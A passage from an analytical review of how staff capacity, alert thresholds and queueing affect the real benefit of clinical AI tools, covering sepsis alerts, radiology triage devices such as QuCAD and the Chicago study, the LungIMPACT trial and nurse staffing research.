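APLUS, a simulator that Wornow and colleagues built at Stanford, can represent such competition. The user describes a workflow as a series of steps, each with a probability or a daily limit, and the program runs simulated patients through it. APLUS's *Tutorial (PAD)* applies the simulator to three models that screen for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs, with AUROCs of 0.96, 0.91 and 0.81. The tutorial compares two ways of using each model. In the first, a central team of nurses reviews the day's predictions and follows up a fixed number of patients, either those with the highest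 scores or a random selection of those above a threshold. In the second, an alert appears during the patient's visit, and the physician may or may not read it.

The tutorial's example settings include a tight limit several steps after the alert. About 35 patients visit each day, and physicians read 80% of alerts. A specialist then sees two patients a day on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and patients who have waited 30 days give up. The specialist can see at most six of the roughly 245 patients who visit each week, however many the model flags. The simulator reports each model's benefit as a percentage of its benefit without limits, so a hospital can check whether a better model or another clinic day would help more.

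*A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* evaluates models that predict which surgical patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Each simulated day, a provider selects the highest-risk patients, up to a daily limit. Some models give a prediction as soon as surgery ends, and others only on the day of discharge. An earlier prediction gives the provider more days to select the patient, which could make up for lower accuracy.

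*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) accounts for requests to staff that have nothing to do with the AI, which the night-team example leaves out. A nurse may be worried about a patient the system hasn't flagged, and that patient competes for the same staff time. The paper's example has 100 people whose need for a service is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Ten percent of unflagged people request the service, compared with 60% of flagged people. The algorithm ranks everyone perfectly, and the provider can serve 20 people, chosen at random from those who ask. The last column shows the total need of the people served, which follows from these assumptions.

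| Share of people flagged | Requests | People served | Total need served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 15 | 9.8 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 25 | 20 | 14.2 |
| 40% | 30 | 20 | 14.0 |

Flagging too few people leaves places empty, while flagging too many lets people with less need take places from people with more. The best share to flag is slightly higher than the share that exactly fills the places, because the extra flagged people displace some unflagged people whose need is lower still. In this example, though, filling the places provides nearly all the gain, and fine-tuning the share further adds about 1%. If only flagged people asked for the service, it would be best to flag just enough people to fill the places, as with the threshold that gives the night team eight alerts.

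Chan and colleagues simulated a workflow that the NewYork-Presbyterian hospital system was considering, using records of 85,160 patient encounters at eight hospitals. In this workflow, a physician assistant covers about 200 patients in an eight-hour shift. The researchers varied how many of those patients the assistant had time to check, from 10 to 100. Fixed thresholds that flagged the 20% or 40% of patients with the highest risk scores led to timely treatment for up to 40% fewer sepsis cases than the best threshold for the available time. With Epic's updated model, the best threshold when time was short flagged only about 16 of the 200 patients.

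The simulation also reversed the AUROC ranking of two models. Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.826, and one that the researchers trained had 0.806. But when the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, the researchers' model found 13% more cases on average and up to 23% more. AUROC gives equal weight to every threshold, including many that flag far more patients than anyone could check. The researchers' model was better at the high thresholds that a busy assistant would use. Chan and colleagues propose a measure called Operational AUC, which counts only the thresholds that suit the staff time available.

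The exact percentages depend on how staff behave. The researchers assumed that the assistant would check 10% of unflagged patients and 60% of flagged ones, based on a clinician's advice rather than records of what assistants did. At 10%, colleagues' requests alone would mean about 20 checks a shift, more than the assistant could manage at the lowest capacities. The reversal depends less on these assumptions, because it can occur whenever two models do well at different thresholds.

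Public agencies outside medicine face the same choice between better predictions and more staff. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) analyses how they might divide their effort between improving a model and screening more people, and concludes that prediction is not always the most important part. The better choice depends on the starting point and the cost. For the night team, halving the false alerts would raise the number of sick patients reached from 2.4 to 3.7, and adding a second reviewer would raise it to 4.7, but the better model might be much cheaper than another nurse on every shift.

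### Thresholds chosen for workload

Hospitals can also decide how much work their staff can handle and choose an alert threshold to fit, since they can usually set the threshold themselves. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that Epic recommended a score of 25 for first evaluating its updated model, but that each health system sets its own threshold.

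The choice of alarm threshold can greatly change the workload. *Predicting sepsis onset using a machine learned causal probabilistic network algorithm* describes SepsisFinder, a model with an AUROC of 0.95. Depending on the threshold, it produced an average of 0.1 to 0.9 alarms per admission and 2.5 to 9.9 false alarms for each true one. In a hospital that admits 100 patients a day, that would mean 10 to 90 alarms a day. If each took 15 minutes to review, staff would need 2.5 to 22.5 hours a day to review them all.

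The University of Pennsylvania set the threshold for its sepsis alert aiming for about 10 alerts a day. At 15 minutes each, that is two and a half hours of work, which a hospital can plan for. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* similarly chooses a threshold for palliative care based on the share of patients the hospital wants to flag. Its analysis also allows for patients who would have received the right care without an alert, so it counts only the benefit the model adds.

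A target number of alerts is easy to explain to staff, but it doesn't show how many patients the system misses. If the night team's hospital raised the threshold until only eight alerts came, the share of alerts reviewed would rise from 30% to 100%, and managers might well consider the problem solved. The team would reach roughly twice as many sick patients, but about five of the ten would now get no alert, and a count of ignored alerts would not include them.

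*Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026) shows that a tight limit on false alerts can leave most episodes of low blood pressure during surgery undetected. The researchers tested models that warn of these episodes, choosing thresholds to stay within a set number of false alerts per hour. On new patients, one of these alert policies gave a false alert about once every four hours of monitoring. It caught 96 of 589 episodes, or 16%, and 14% of its alerts were correct. The researchers caution that the false-alert rate on new patients may not match the limit they set on earlier data. They also say that such a limit is no substitute for net benefit, because it doesn't weigh the harm of a missed warning against that of an unnecessary one.

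Hospitals can use both net benefit and staff workload to choose an alert threshold. *Decision Curve Analysis for Evaluating Machine Learning Models* describes a model that predicts which intensive care patients will leave the unit the next day, so that staff can recruit them for a clinical trial. The researchers calculated net benefit across a range of thresholds and looked for one that would identify enough eligible patients while keeping the recruiters' workload manageable. Whichever method a hospital uses, it has to recheck the threshold when its patients change. For example, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many.

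### How staff respond to alerts

The most detailed measurements of time spent on alerts are for ordinary pop-ups in patient records, not AI alerts. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) analysed 1.2 million pop-ups that physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners saw at Duke University Health System in 2015 and 2016. They closed 67% of inpatient alerts in under three seconds. The median clinician saw 12 alerts a month and spent 49 seconds a month on inpatient alerts.

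These figures suggest that alerts don't overload staff by taking up their time. The researchers also conclude that time is unlikely to be the cause of alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after too many alerts. They suspect the cause is the interruptions and the large number of unimportant messages. Only 4.3% of the pop-ups were patient safety alerts, and many of the others were requests for missing data or reminders about forgotten tasks.

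But the study measured how long an alert stayed on the screen, not how long staff then took to examine the patient, which is most of the work after a sepsis alert. The night-team example depends heavily on that time. If each review took 5 minutes instead of 15, the team could complete 24 of the 27 and reach about seven sick patients. If it took 30 minutes, the team could complete four and reach about one. Very short screen times may also be a sign of pressure, since staff can save time by closing alerts unread.

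The 5% of clinicians with the heaviest alert load saw 41% of all the alerts, an average of 169 a month each, and residents were overrepresented among them. A hospital that looked only at the median would miss these clinicians, who are the most likely to stop reading alerts.

During the study, Duke introduced an alert about uncontrolled blood pressure that required clinicians to give a reason or a plan. As they became familiar with it, the median time they spent on it fell from 10 seconds in the first two months to 6 seconds from the third month on. They may have learned to answer faster or begun to answer without thinking, and it isn't possible to tell which from screen times. Inpatient clinicians spent about 7 seconds on alerts that required a typed or selected reply, compared with just over 2 seconds on those that needed a single click. Requiring a reply therefore adds to clinicians' work,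 though it may also make them think.

Overrides, in which staff dismiss an alert or decide against its advice, are also hard to interpret unless someone checks how many of the patients whose alerts were overridden were sick. The APLUS tutorial cites studies in which clinicians overrode up to 96% of alerts. But even a perfect reviewer on the invented ward would dismiss 19 of the 27 alerts, or 70%, because they are false. In the TREWS study, staff confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*.

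When one staff member dismisses an alert, that can also affect what a colleague does. Nurses often see a sepsis alert first, but a physician has to order the antibiotics. *It Takes Two to Make It Right* examines the connection between nurses' responses to sepsis alerts and physicians' compliance with sepsis care steps. If the two are linked, a hospital that measures only physicians' responses could blame them for a delay that began earlier.

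Surveys can explore why people dismiss alerts, but they record what people say they would do. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a 1,140-bed hospital in Timișoara, Romania, which was gradually introducing AI risk scores and prompts. The nurses read short scenarios, such as one in which a risk score flags a patient who seems stable, and rated how likely they would be to override the advice. The researchers classed 27% of the nurses as tending to trust AI too much, 41% as having balanced trust and 32% as resisting it.

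Alert fatigue had the strongest association with nurses' intention to override of the factors studied. Moral distress, the strain of feeling unable to do what one believes is right, accounted for part of this association. The indirect link through moral distress was weaker among nurses who felt safe speaking up in their teams. Clej and colleagues conclude that nurses' responses depend less on the technology than on workload, ethical strain and team climate.

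The survey can't support so broad a conclusion. It did not measure how accurate the alerts were or how many each nurse received, so it can't be used to compare the technology with anything else. Part of the main association may also come from overlap between the questions, because the alert fatigue scale asked nurses whether they dismissed alerts without fully reading them, which is close to asking whether they override alerts. Because the nurses answered everything at one time, those who already disliked the system may have reported more fatigue. Only 47 of the 239 nurses had received formal training on any of the AI tools. The hospital also had no logs that the researchers could use to check whether nurses who said they would override alerts did so on the ward.

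## AI that reorders the radiology reading queue

Unlike an alert on a ward, an AI triage device mostly doesn't create new tasks, because a radiologist has to read every scan anyway. Radiologists usually read scans in order of arrival, except in emergencies when a physician asks for an immediate reading. If the device detects an urgent finding, such as a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs), it moves the scan up the reading list or flags it. The night team similarly reviewed the highest scores first.

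A device that reorders the reading queue can't save a patient more time than the patient would have spent waiting in it. If a radiologist is free when the scan arrives, even a perfectly accurate device saves no time.

### How long a scan waits

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, estimates the wait from the arrival rate (the number of scans that arrive per hour) and the reading rate (the number one radiologist can read per hour without a break). Traffic intensity, written ρ (rho), is the arrival rate divided by the combined reading rate of everyone on duty. It is also the share of time the readers are busy. If 5.4 scans arrive per hour and the only radiologist on duty can read 6, ρ is 0.9.

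Suppose this radiologist needs 10 minutes per scan on average. Scans arrive at random, and reading times follow an exponential distribution, with many short readings and a few long ones. The radiologist finishes the current scan before opening a flagged one, which queueing theorists call non-preemptive priority.

A new scan first waits for the radiologist to finish the current one. On average this takes

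R = ρ × mean reading time

The radiologist is busy a fraction ρ of the time. If a new scan arrives during a reading, that reading has on average a full 10 minutes left, because scans are more likely to arrive during long readings than short ones. At ρ = 0.9, R is therefore 0.9 × 10 = 9 minutes.

Without AI, the new scan then waits for every scan already in the list. If the average wait is W minutes, the list holds on average the scans that arrive in W minutes, which take ρ × W minutes to read. So W = R + ρW, which gives

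Ordinary wait = R/(1 − ρ)

A flagged scan waits only for the current scan and for other flagged scans ahead of it. If ρ₁ is the load from flagged scans, meaning the share of time that the radiologist spends reading them, the same reasoning gives

Flagged wait = R/(1 − ρ₁)

An unflagged scan waits for everything ahead of it and also for any flagged scans that arrive later and overtake it:

Unflagged wait = R/((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ))

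Suppose that the device flags 10% of scans and has a sensitivity of 90%. At ρ = 0.9, ρ₁ is 0.09. The device flags nine in ten patients with the disease, who wait 9.9 minutes, and misses the tenth, who waits 98.9 minutes. The average wait for patients with the disease is 18.8 minutes instead of 90, a reduction of about 71 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for quieter and busier departments, with all times in minutes.

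| ρ | Ordinary wait | Flagged wait | Unflagged wait | Mean saving for diseased patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.50 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.70 | 23.3 | 7.5 | 25.1 | 14.1 |
| 0.80 | 40.0 | 8.7 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| 0.90 | 90.0 | 9.9 | 98.9 | 71.2 |
| 0.95 | 190.0 | 10.5 | 209.9 | 159.6 |

The same device saves about 71 minutes at ρ = 0.9 and about 4 minutes at ρ = 0.5. Combining the three formulas shows how much of this depends on accuracy:

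Mean saving = ρ × R × (sensitivity − share flagged)/((1 − ρ)(1 − ρ₁))

A device that flagged 10% of scans at random would have a sensitivity of 10% and save no time. But once a device is reasonably accurate, the queue affects the time saved far more than further gains in accuracy do. Raising the device's sensitivity from 90% to 100% would increase the saving from 71 to 80 minutes in the busy department, and by about half a minute in the quiet one.

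Staffing has a much larger effect. If a second radiologist joined the first at ρ = 0.9, ρ would halve to 0.45 and the ordinary wait would fall from 90 minutes to 2.5, by the standard formula for two readers. The device would then save diseased patients only about one minute. A second radiologist would shorten the wait for every patient, whereas the device only redistributes the waiting. With one reader at ρ = 0.9, the average wait is still 90 minutes with the device, because for each flagged patient who waits 80 minutes less, nine unflagged patients each wait about 9 minutes more.

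These formulas give long-run averages and apply only when ρ is below 1. If scans arrive faster than the staff can read them, the list keeps growing, and unflagged scans may wait until demand falls.

### The QuCAD model

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, built a more detailed version of this calculation. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) account for more than one radiologist, emergencies that go ahead of everything else, and different reading times for scans with and without disease. They also wrote software, since named QuCAD, that places each simulated scan in two copies of the same department, one with the device and one without, and compares the waits.

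QuCAD assumes that a radiologist stops reading the current scan as soon as a flagged one arrives. In the example above, interrupting in this way would cut the wait for flagged scans at ρ = 0.9 from 9.9 minutes to about one. The researchers acknowledge that some radiologists prefer to finish the current scan first, but point out that many devices are designed for immediate reading.

These results agree with the simpler formulas that a triage device saves the most time in a busy, short-staffed department. Emergencies made little difference to the saving, even when they were half of all scans, probably because they delay other patients about equally with and without the device. For one radiologist and 10-minute readings, the reported saving is about 2 minutes at ρ = 0.3 and about an hour at ρ = 0.8. The hour looks too high, since the wait without the device is only 40 minutes at ρ = 0.8, but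 the saving does rise steeply as ρ increases.

### The test in Chicago

The FDA group then compared QuCAD's predictions with real waiting times. In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) studied 11,252 chest CT scans ordered for suspected pulmonary embolism at the University of Chicago's medical centre between January 2018 and April 2022. Partway through, the hospital introduced Aidoc's triage device BriefCase, which had a reported sensitivity of 90.6% and specificity of 89.9%. For patients who had an embolism, the researchers measured turnaround time from the end of the scan to the first radiology report. They separated work hours (weekdays from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m.) from off-hours (nights, weekends and holidays).

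| | Work hours | Off-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean turnaround before the device | 68.9 min | 44.8 min |
| Mean turnaround with the device | 46.7 min | 42.0 min |
| Observed saving (95% confidence interval) | 22.2 min (5.9 to 38.6) | 2.8 min (−11.1 to 16.7) |
| Saving predicted by QuCAD | 29.6 min | 2.1 min |
| Mean time between arriving scans | 2.17 min | 3.19 min |

The device saved 22 minutes in work hours. The off-hours saving of 2.8 minutes was not statistically significant. Much of the work-hours gain came from the longest waits. Before the device, one patient in 40 waited more than 425 minutes for a report; afterwards, one in 40 waited more than 199 minutes. The median fell by less, from 35.4 to 22.4 minutes.

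A difference of one minute between arrivals can explain this because the radiologists who read these scans also read many others, and embolism cases made up only 0.3% of their list. Residents took an average of 12.1 minutes to read a scan with an embolism, and QuCAD used an average of 6.15 minutes for all other scans. If three radiologists are reading, these figures give a ρ of about 0.95 in work hours and 0.64 in off-hours. The standard formula for three readers then gives an ordinary wait of about 35 minutes in work hours and 2.4 minutes in off-hours, when a flagged scan had almost no queue to skip.

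The Chicago off-hours were quiet for the number of readers, assuming there were three, so the results don't show that triage devices fail at night. Thompson and colleagues calculate that with one reader fewer and slightly slower arrivals, the off-hours saving could have been nearly an hour. A fourth reader in work hours would have reduced the predicted saving almost to zero.

The number of radiologists is also the weakest part of the test. The hospital's timestamps didn't show how many were available, and the department said it typically had three or four. The researchers ran the model with two to five and compared the results for three with the observed savings. They used three for both work hours and off-hours, although many hospitals have fewer radiologists at night. Since adding or removing one radiologist can change the predicted saving from half an hour to nothing, the close match is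 weaker support for QuCAD than it first appears. The confidence interval for work hours is also so wide that any prediction between 6 and 39 minutes would fit.

The model accounts for the change in turnaround better than for the total turnaround time. The calculated wait plus the time to read the patient's own scan comes to about 48 minutes in work hours and 15 in off-hours, but the actual averages before the device were 69 and 45. Patients waited the other 20 to 30 minutes for reasons outside the model. For example, senior radiologists have other duties, so staff who are on site may not be reading. A list at ρ = 0.95 can also take days to settle to its long-run average, and a working day lasts only nine hours.

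The before-and-after design also makes it harder to attribute the change to the device. The 23-month period before its introduction ended around the end of 2019, so nearly all of the 29 months that followed fell in the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of scans that showed an embolism rose from 13.3% to 16.2%, and the group of readers changed too. The off-hours result offers some reassurance, because a general speed-up would probably have shortened off-hours turnaround as well. But a change in daytime staffing alone could have produced the same pattern.

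Thompson and colleagues also excluded 5,327 of the original 16,579 scans, nearly a third, because the recorded report time came before the recorded end of the scan. Staff had typed in the end of the scan by hand, sometimes late. The researchers think this affected both periods about equally. However, a late entry is most likely to put the end of the scan after the report when the report was very quick. If the device led to more quick reports, the exclusions would have removed more of them from the later period and made the time saved look smaller than it was.

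The time saving was statistically significant in work hours but not in off-hours, which doesn't prove that the two savings differ. The estimated difference is 19 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 41 minutes, calculated from the published intervals. The Chicago data come from one hospital and fit the queueing explanation well, but they don't rule out a similar saving at all hours.

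### Why earlier studies disagreed

Thompson and colleagues undertook the Chicago study because earlier results for suspected pulmonary embolism had conflicted. In 2021, Schmuelling and colleagues found a non-significant saving of 7 minutes. In 2023, Rothenberg and colleagues found a non-significant drop in mean turnaround from 52.1 to 44.0 minutes, while Batra and colleagues found a significant saving of about 12 minutes. Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI Improve Triage of CT Pulmonary Angiography Exams for Acute PE* reports that the Batra study covered 2,501 scans and used BriefCase, the same product as in Chicago.

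Differences in traffic intensity could explain these results, but the results may conflict less than they seem to. The savings of 7, 8 and 12 minutes are close together, and all three lie within the Chicago confidence interval for work hours. The studies differ mainly in whether the saving was statistically significant, which depends partly on how many patients each one included.

The queue better explains the very large savings. Scans ordered for another reason sometimes show an embolism, and these scans can wait in a routine list for days. Topff and colleagues found that a triage device cut the median turnaround for such patients from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148. The review *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024) describes a similar drop, from 512 minutes to 19, in the median time to report non-urgent head scans that the AI flagged.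 A department that already reported every scan within an hour could not save this much time.

Yet Savage and colleagues also studied embolisms found by chance and saw no significant change. Under QuCAD, a shorter list or more readers would explain this. To test that explanation, researchers would need each hospital's arrival rate, reading times and number of readers. Without these figures, traffic intensity can explain almost any result after the fact.

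Turnaround time also depends on how a device presents its output. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises Momin and colleagues' systematic review of 38 studies, in which devices that reordered the list cut turnaround time by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for devices that only displayed a notification. A notification works only if a radiologist notices it and chooses to open the scan early. The review also found the largest gains in outpatient care and where the disease was common. The outpatient result fits the queueing explanation, since outpatient scans can usually wait longer.

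### Patients who wait longer

A patient with an urgent condition can lose time if the device misses the condition or if the hospital has no device designed to detect it.

At ρ = 0.9, a missed patient in the earlier example waits 99 minutes on average instead of 90, but the delay varies between patients. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated a Hamburg hospital where software sorted chest X-rays by urgency, and they warn that missed cases can sink to the end of the list and wait dangerously long. Hospitals can limit this risk by moving any scan to the front once it has waited a set time. The neuroimaging review found two studies of AI that sorted head scans before radiologists read them, and neither examined how much the delays might harm unflagged patients.

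Conditions that no device detects become a larger problem as hospitals install more devices. The FDA has cleared more than 87 devices for triage, most of which look for a single condition. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extends QuCAD to several devices and diseases. It models one radiologist who reads brain scans for three urgent conditions: large vessel occlusion (a clot blocking a major artery of the brain), subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding into the space around the brain) and subdural haemorrhage (bleeding between the brain's outer coverings). The paper ranks them in that order of urgency, but only for demonstration.

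In the simplest scenario, the only device looked for occlusions. It shortened the wait for patients with an occlusion by more than it lengthened the wait for patients with subdural haemorrhage. Lowering the threshold for flagging saved occlusion patients more time until the device was also flagging about 20% of scans without an occlusion. At that point, patients with subdural haemorrhage waited up to about 15 minutes longer than without the device. With more false positives, occlusion patients saved less time, and the delay for patients with subdural haemorrhage grew to about 50 minutes.

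Adding a device for subdural haemorrhage made those patients' wait shorter than it would be with no devices, instead of longer, and delayed occlusion patients only slightly. But patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage, which Mastrianni and colleagues ranked second in urgency, had no device and fell behind both groups, almost to the back of the list. The researchers report this delay mainly in graphs, but the formulas above give an estimate. With the researchers' inputs, 30-minute readings and ρ = 0.8, the ordinary wait is two hours. The two devices shorten it by a little over 80 minutes for both occlusion and subdural patients, and lengthen it by about 20 minutes for subarachnoid patients.

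Ranking the flagged scans doesn't solve this problem. In the study, putting suspected occlusions ahead of suspected subdural haemorrhages saved occlusion patients more time than giving all flagged scans equal priority, and saved subdural patients slightly less. The delay for subarachnoid patients was about the same. A less specific subdural device would help subarachnoid patients, because it would flag some of their scans by mistake.

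Mastrianni and colleagues have not yet confirmed these predictions with hospital data. They had to assume the mix of scan types, and they assumed a single radiologist to estimate the largest likely savings and delays. Their practical advice doesn't depend on the exact figures. A hospital that measures turnaround only for the conditions its devices detect will overlook the patients whose scans are delayed.

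### Randomised trials

Randomisation can prevent staffing differences between groups, the problem that weakened the Chicago study. *A Prospective Randomized Clinical Trial for Measuring Radiology Study Reporting Time* (Wismüller and Stockmaster, 2020) reports an early trial at Strong Memorial Hospital in Rochester, New York. Over 14 days, Aidoc software analysed 620 head CT scans and found signs of bleeding in 122. The system randomly displayed a flag for 66 of these scans and hid it for the other 56. Radiologists who saw an unflagged scan couldn't tell whether the software had found no signs of bleeding or the system had hidden the flag.

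Mean turnaround was 73 minutes with the flag and 132 minutes without it. Both groups went through the same shifts with the same radiologists, so a change in staffing can't explain the difference. But turnaround times varied enormously, and the significance test was one-sided, so it could detect only a saving. A conventional 95% confidence interval for the saving runs from about zero to two hours. The design also slightly exaggerates the benefit, because flagged scans move ahead of scans in the comparison group and delay them. In the example at ρ = 0.9, this comparison would show a gap of 89 minutes, while the true saving for a flagged patient is 80 minutes.

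The largest trial so far, LungIMPACT, tested whether quicker reports lead to quicker diagnoses. It covered 93,326 chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts, all requested by primary care doctors, and its results appear in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The AI, qXR, marked any possible abnormalities on every X-ray. On randomly chosen days, it also flagged suspected abnormal X-rays on the reading list so that staff could report them first. The researchers randomised by day partly to even out differences in staffing.

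| Median time from chest X-ray | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| To a CT scan, for any reason | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Prioritisation shortened the median time to a report by 13 hours, but none of the later differences was statistically significant. The 558 patients with lung cancer were diagnosed at similar stages in both groups. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use AI to prioritise X-rays in this setting.

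This result is unsurprising because thirteen hours is about 1% of the 46 days patients typically waited for a diagnosis. The trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 days, which quicker reports could have produced only if they had also led to much earlier CT scans. English guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. Only 477 patients' CT scans met the 72-hour limit, 241 with prioritisation and 236 without. In an announcement by University College London Hospitals, UCLH (2026), Woznitza said, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". He listed the CT appointment, the clinic slot and the meeting at which specialists discuss the case.

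An earlier trial suggests that removing those later delays might shorten the time to diagnosis. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (2022) reports that this time fell by half when radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, also reported them immediately. Woznitza and colleagues, some of whom worked on that trial, give the medians as 63 and 32 days. Patients whose X-rays looked suspicious could have a CT scan the same day, so the trial changed what happened after the report as well as how soon the report came. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

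LungIMPACT compared prioritised with unprioritised lists, and staff had the AI's markings in both, so it can't show whether the markings themselves help. It found no effect on time to CT or diagnosis at any site or in any quarter, but it didn't compare busy days with quiet ones.

They knew of only one other randomised study testing prioritisation of chest X-rays, in Glasgow. *The RADICAL Study*, from the University of Glasgow, describes 87,000 X-rays at nine hospitals and says the project has shown that AI triage is technically feasible, but it gives no waiting times. A more recent publication from the project, *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms*, evaluates accuracy.

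### Reordering work and adding work

Short staffing can make AI more or less useful, depending on whether the AI adds to the staff's work. As ρ rises, a device that only reorders the list saves more time, but a system that gives the same staff extra work does more harm, because a small increase in reading time can greatly lengthen a busy queue.

Suppose an AI tool adds 30 seconds to each 10-minute reading, perhaps because the radiologist has to check its markings. With one radiologist at ρ = 0.5, the ordinary wait increases from 10.0 to 11.6 minutes. At ρ = 0.9, the extra work raises ρ to 0.945, and the wait doubles from 90 to 180 minutes.

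In LungIMPACT, the AI and the radiology report disagreed on 30% of X-rays. If an X-ray takes two minutes to report, spending only 20 extra seconds on each disagreement would increase the reporting workload by 5%. Reporting staff said they could dismiss most false positives quickly, but Woznitza and colleagues still consider the potential extra work substantial.

The neuroimaging review gives another example of added work, from a study that used AI as a second reader after the radiologist. Among 5,965 cases, the AI found two brain haemorrhages that radiologists had missed. In another 59, the AI missed bleeding that the radiologist had correctly identified. Checking every disagreement would have meant spending time on those 59 cases for no benefit, though finding the two missed haemorrhages might well justify it when staff have time.

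AI can also reduce the work itself, which shortens the wait for everyone in the queue, and the benefit grows with ρ. If a tool cut the average reading from 10 minutes to 8 at ρ = 0.9, the ordinary wait would fall from 90 minutes to about 21, even without reordering. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) tested reordering combined with report drafting at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays without AI, then reported the same X-rays with it at least four weeks later. The median time to write a report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds.

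With AI, mean turnaround fell from 711 to 42 minutes for critical X-rays and from 826 to 88 minutes for normal ones. Reordering alone would have made the normal X-rays wait longer, so most of their gain must have come from something else, which Sridharan and colleagues identify as faster reporting. The size of the gain is doubtful because the study wasn't randomised, the AI session always came second, and the researchers measured turnaround from the start of a reading session instead of the end of each patient's scan. They also didn't test whether the faster reports were as accurate. Radiologists spent a median of 12 seconds on normal X-rays with AI, so a hospital would want to know how many abnormalities they missed.

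Many products both reorder the queue and add work, which shortens the wait for some patients and lengthens it for others. If the triage device in the first example also added 30 seconds to every reading at ρ = 0.9, patients with the disease would wait 30 minutes on average and unflagged patients 199 minutes, compared with 90 minutes for both groups without the device. A hospital that measured turnaround only for patients with the disease would count the device as a success despite the longer wait for unflagged patients.

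## Hospital resources, patient surges and staff shortages

With one extra reader, the triage device in the Chicago radiology department might have saved almost no time. Staffing on hospital wards varies at least as much. Some hospitals have fewer nurses and beds all year round, and any hospital can run short when patients arrive in large numbers or staff leave.

### Nurses per patient

Nurses on general wards in 537 American hospitals looked after an average of 5.5 patients each, but the hospital averages ranged from 2.3 to 10.5. *Hospital nurse staffing and sepsis protocol compliance and outcomes* (Dierkes, Aiken and colleagues, 2022) compared these figures with the records of 252,699 patients aged 65 or over who had sepsis when they arrived. Of these patients, 23% died within 30 days. The odds of death were 9% higher for each extra patient per nurse, which is roughly equivalent to a rise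 in the death rate from 23% to 24.6%.

Cimiotti, Becker and colleagues measured hours of registered nursing per patient per day in 1,958 hospitals (*Association of Registered Nurse Staffing With Mortality Risk of Medicare Beneficiaries*, 2022). The average was 6.2 hours, and each additional hour was associated with 3% lower odds of death within 60 days. They project that 6,360 of the 182,346 deaths in their data (about 3.5%) would not have happened if every hospital had provided at least nine hours.

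Both studies compare different hospitals at one time, so hospitals with more nurses may have had lower death rates for other reasons. In Cimiotti and colleagues' data, the link with staffing was close to zero until they adjusted for differences between patients and hospitals. That could be because large teaching hospitals have more nurses and also treat sicker patients, but it means the result depends on adjusting correctly. *Evaluation of hospital nurse-to-patient staffing ratios and sepsis bundles on patient outcomes* (Lasater, Sloane and colleagues, 2021) found a somewhat stronger link in New York, with 12% higher odds of death in hospital for each extra patient per nurse. Its data appear to overlap with those of Dierkes and colleagues, so the study is only partly independent evidence.

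Slower treatment by busy nurses may not be the main reason that nurse staffing is linked to sepsis deaths. In a national survey that Cimiotti and colleagues cite, 58% of the physicians who ran emergency departments and 48% of the nurse managers did name nurse staffing as the main cause of delays in treating sepsis. American hospitals report how many sepsis patients receive every step of a set of treatments, called a bundle, on time. The steps include a lactate test, blood cultures and antibiotics within three hours, and some patients also need fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. When Dierkes and colleagues held bundle completion constant, the link between staffing and deaths hardly changed, but it should have weakened if more nurses saved lives mainly by completing the bundle sooner.

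Nurses may save lives in ways that the bundle doesn't record, such as noticing that a patient is getting worse after the first treatment. The bundle is also a poor measure of speed, because missing any one step counts as failure. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* examines 255 patients whose care failed the standard. Only 42 failed because of late antibiotics, while 79 had not received enough fluid in time. The paper also reports that the link between completing the bundle and survival disappeared after adjustment for how complicated the patients' illnesses were.

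### Rapid response teams that work all day

A hospital's rapid response team may work around the clock or only for part of the day. *Mortality of patients with hospital-onset sepsis* (Hyun, Lee and colleagues, 2022) covers 405 patients who developed sepsis on the wards of 11 South Korean hospitals, five of which had round-the-clock teams. In those five hospitals, 60.6% of patients received the full three-hour sepsis bundle, compared with 42.6% in the other six. The study did not test any AI system, but it matters for AI because an alert at 3 a.m. is less useful if the response team is off duty.

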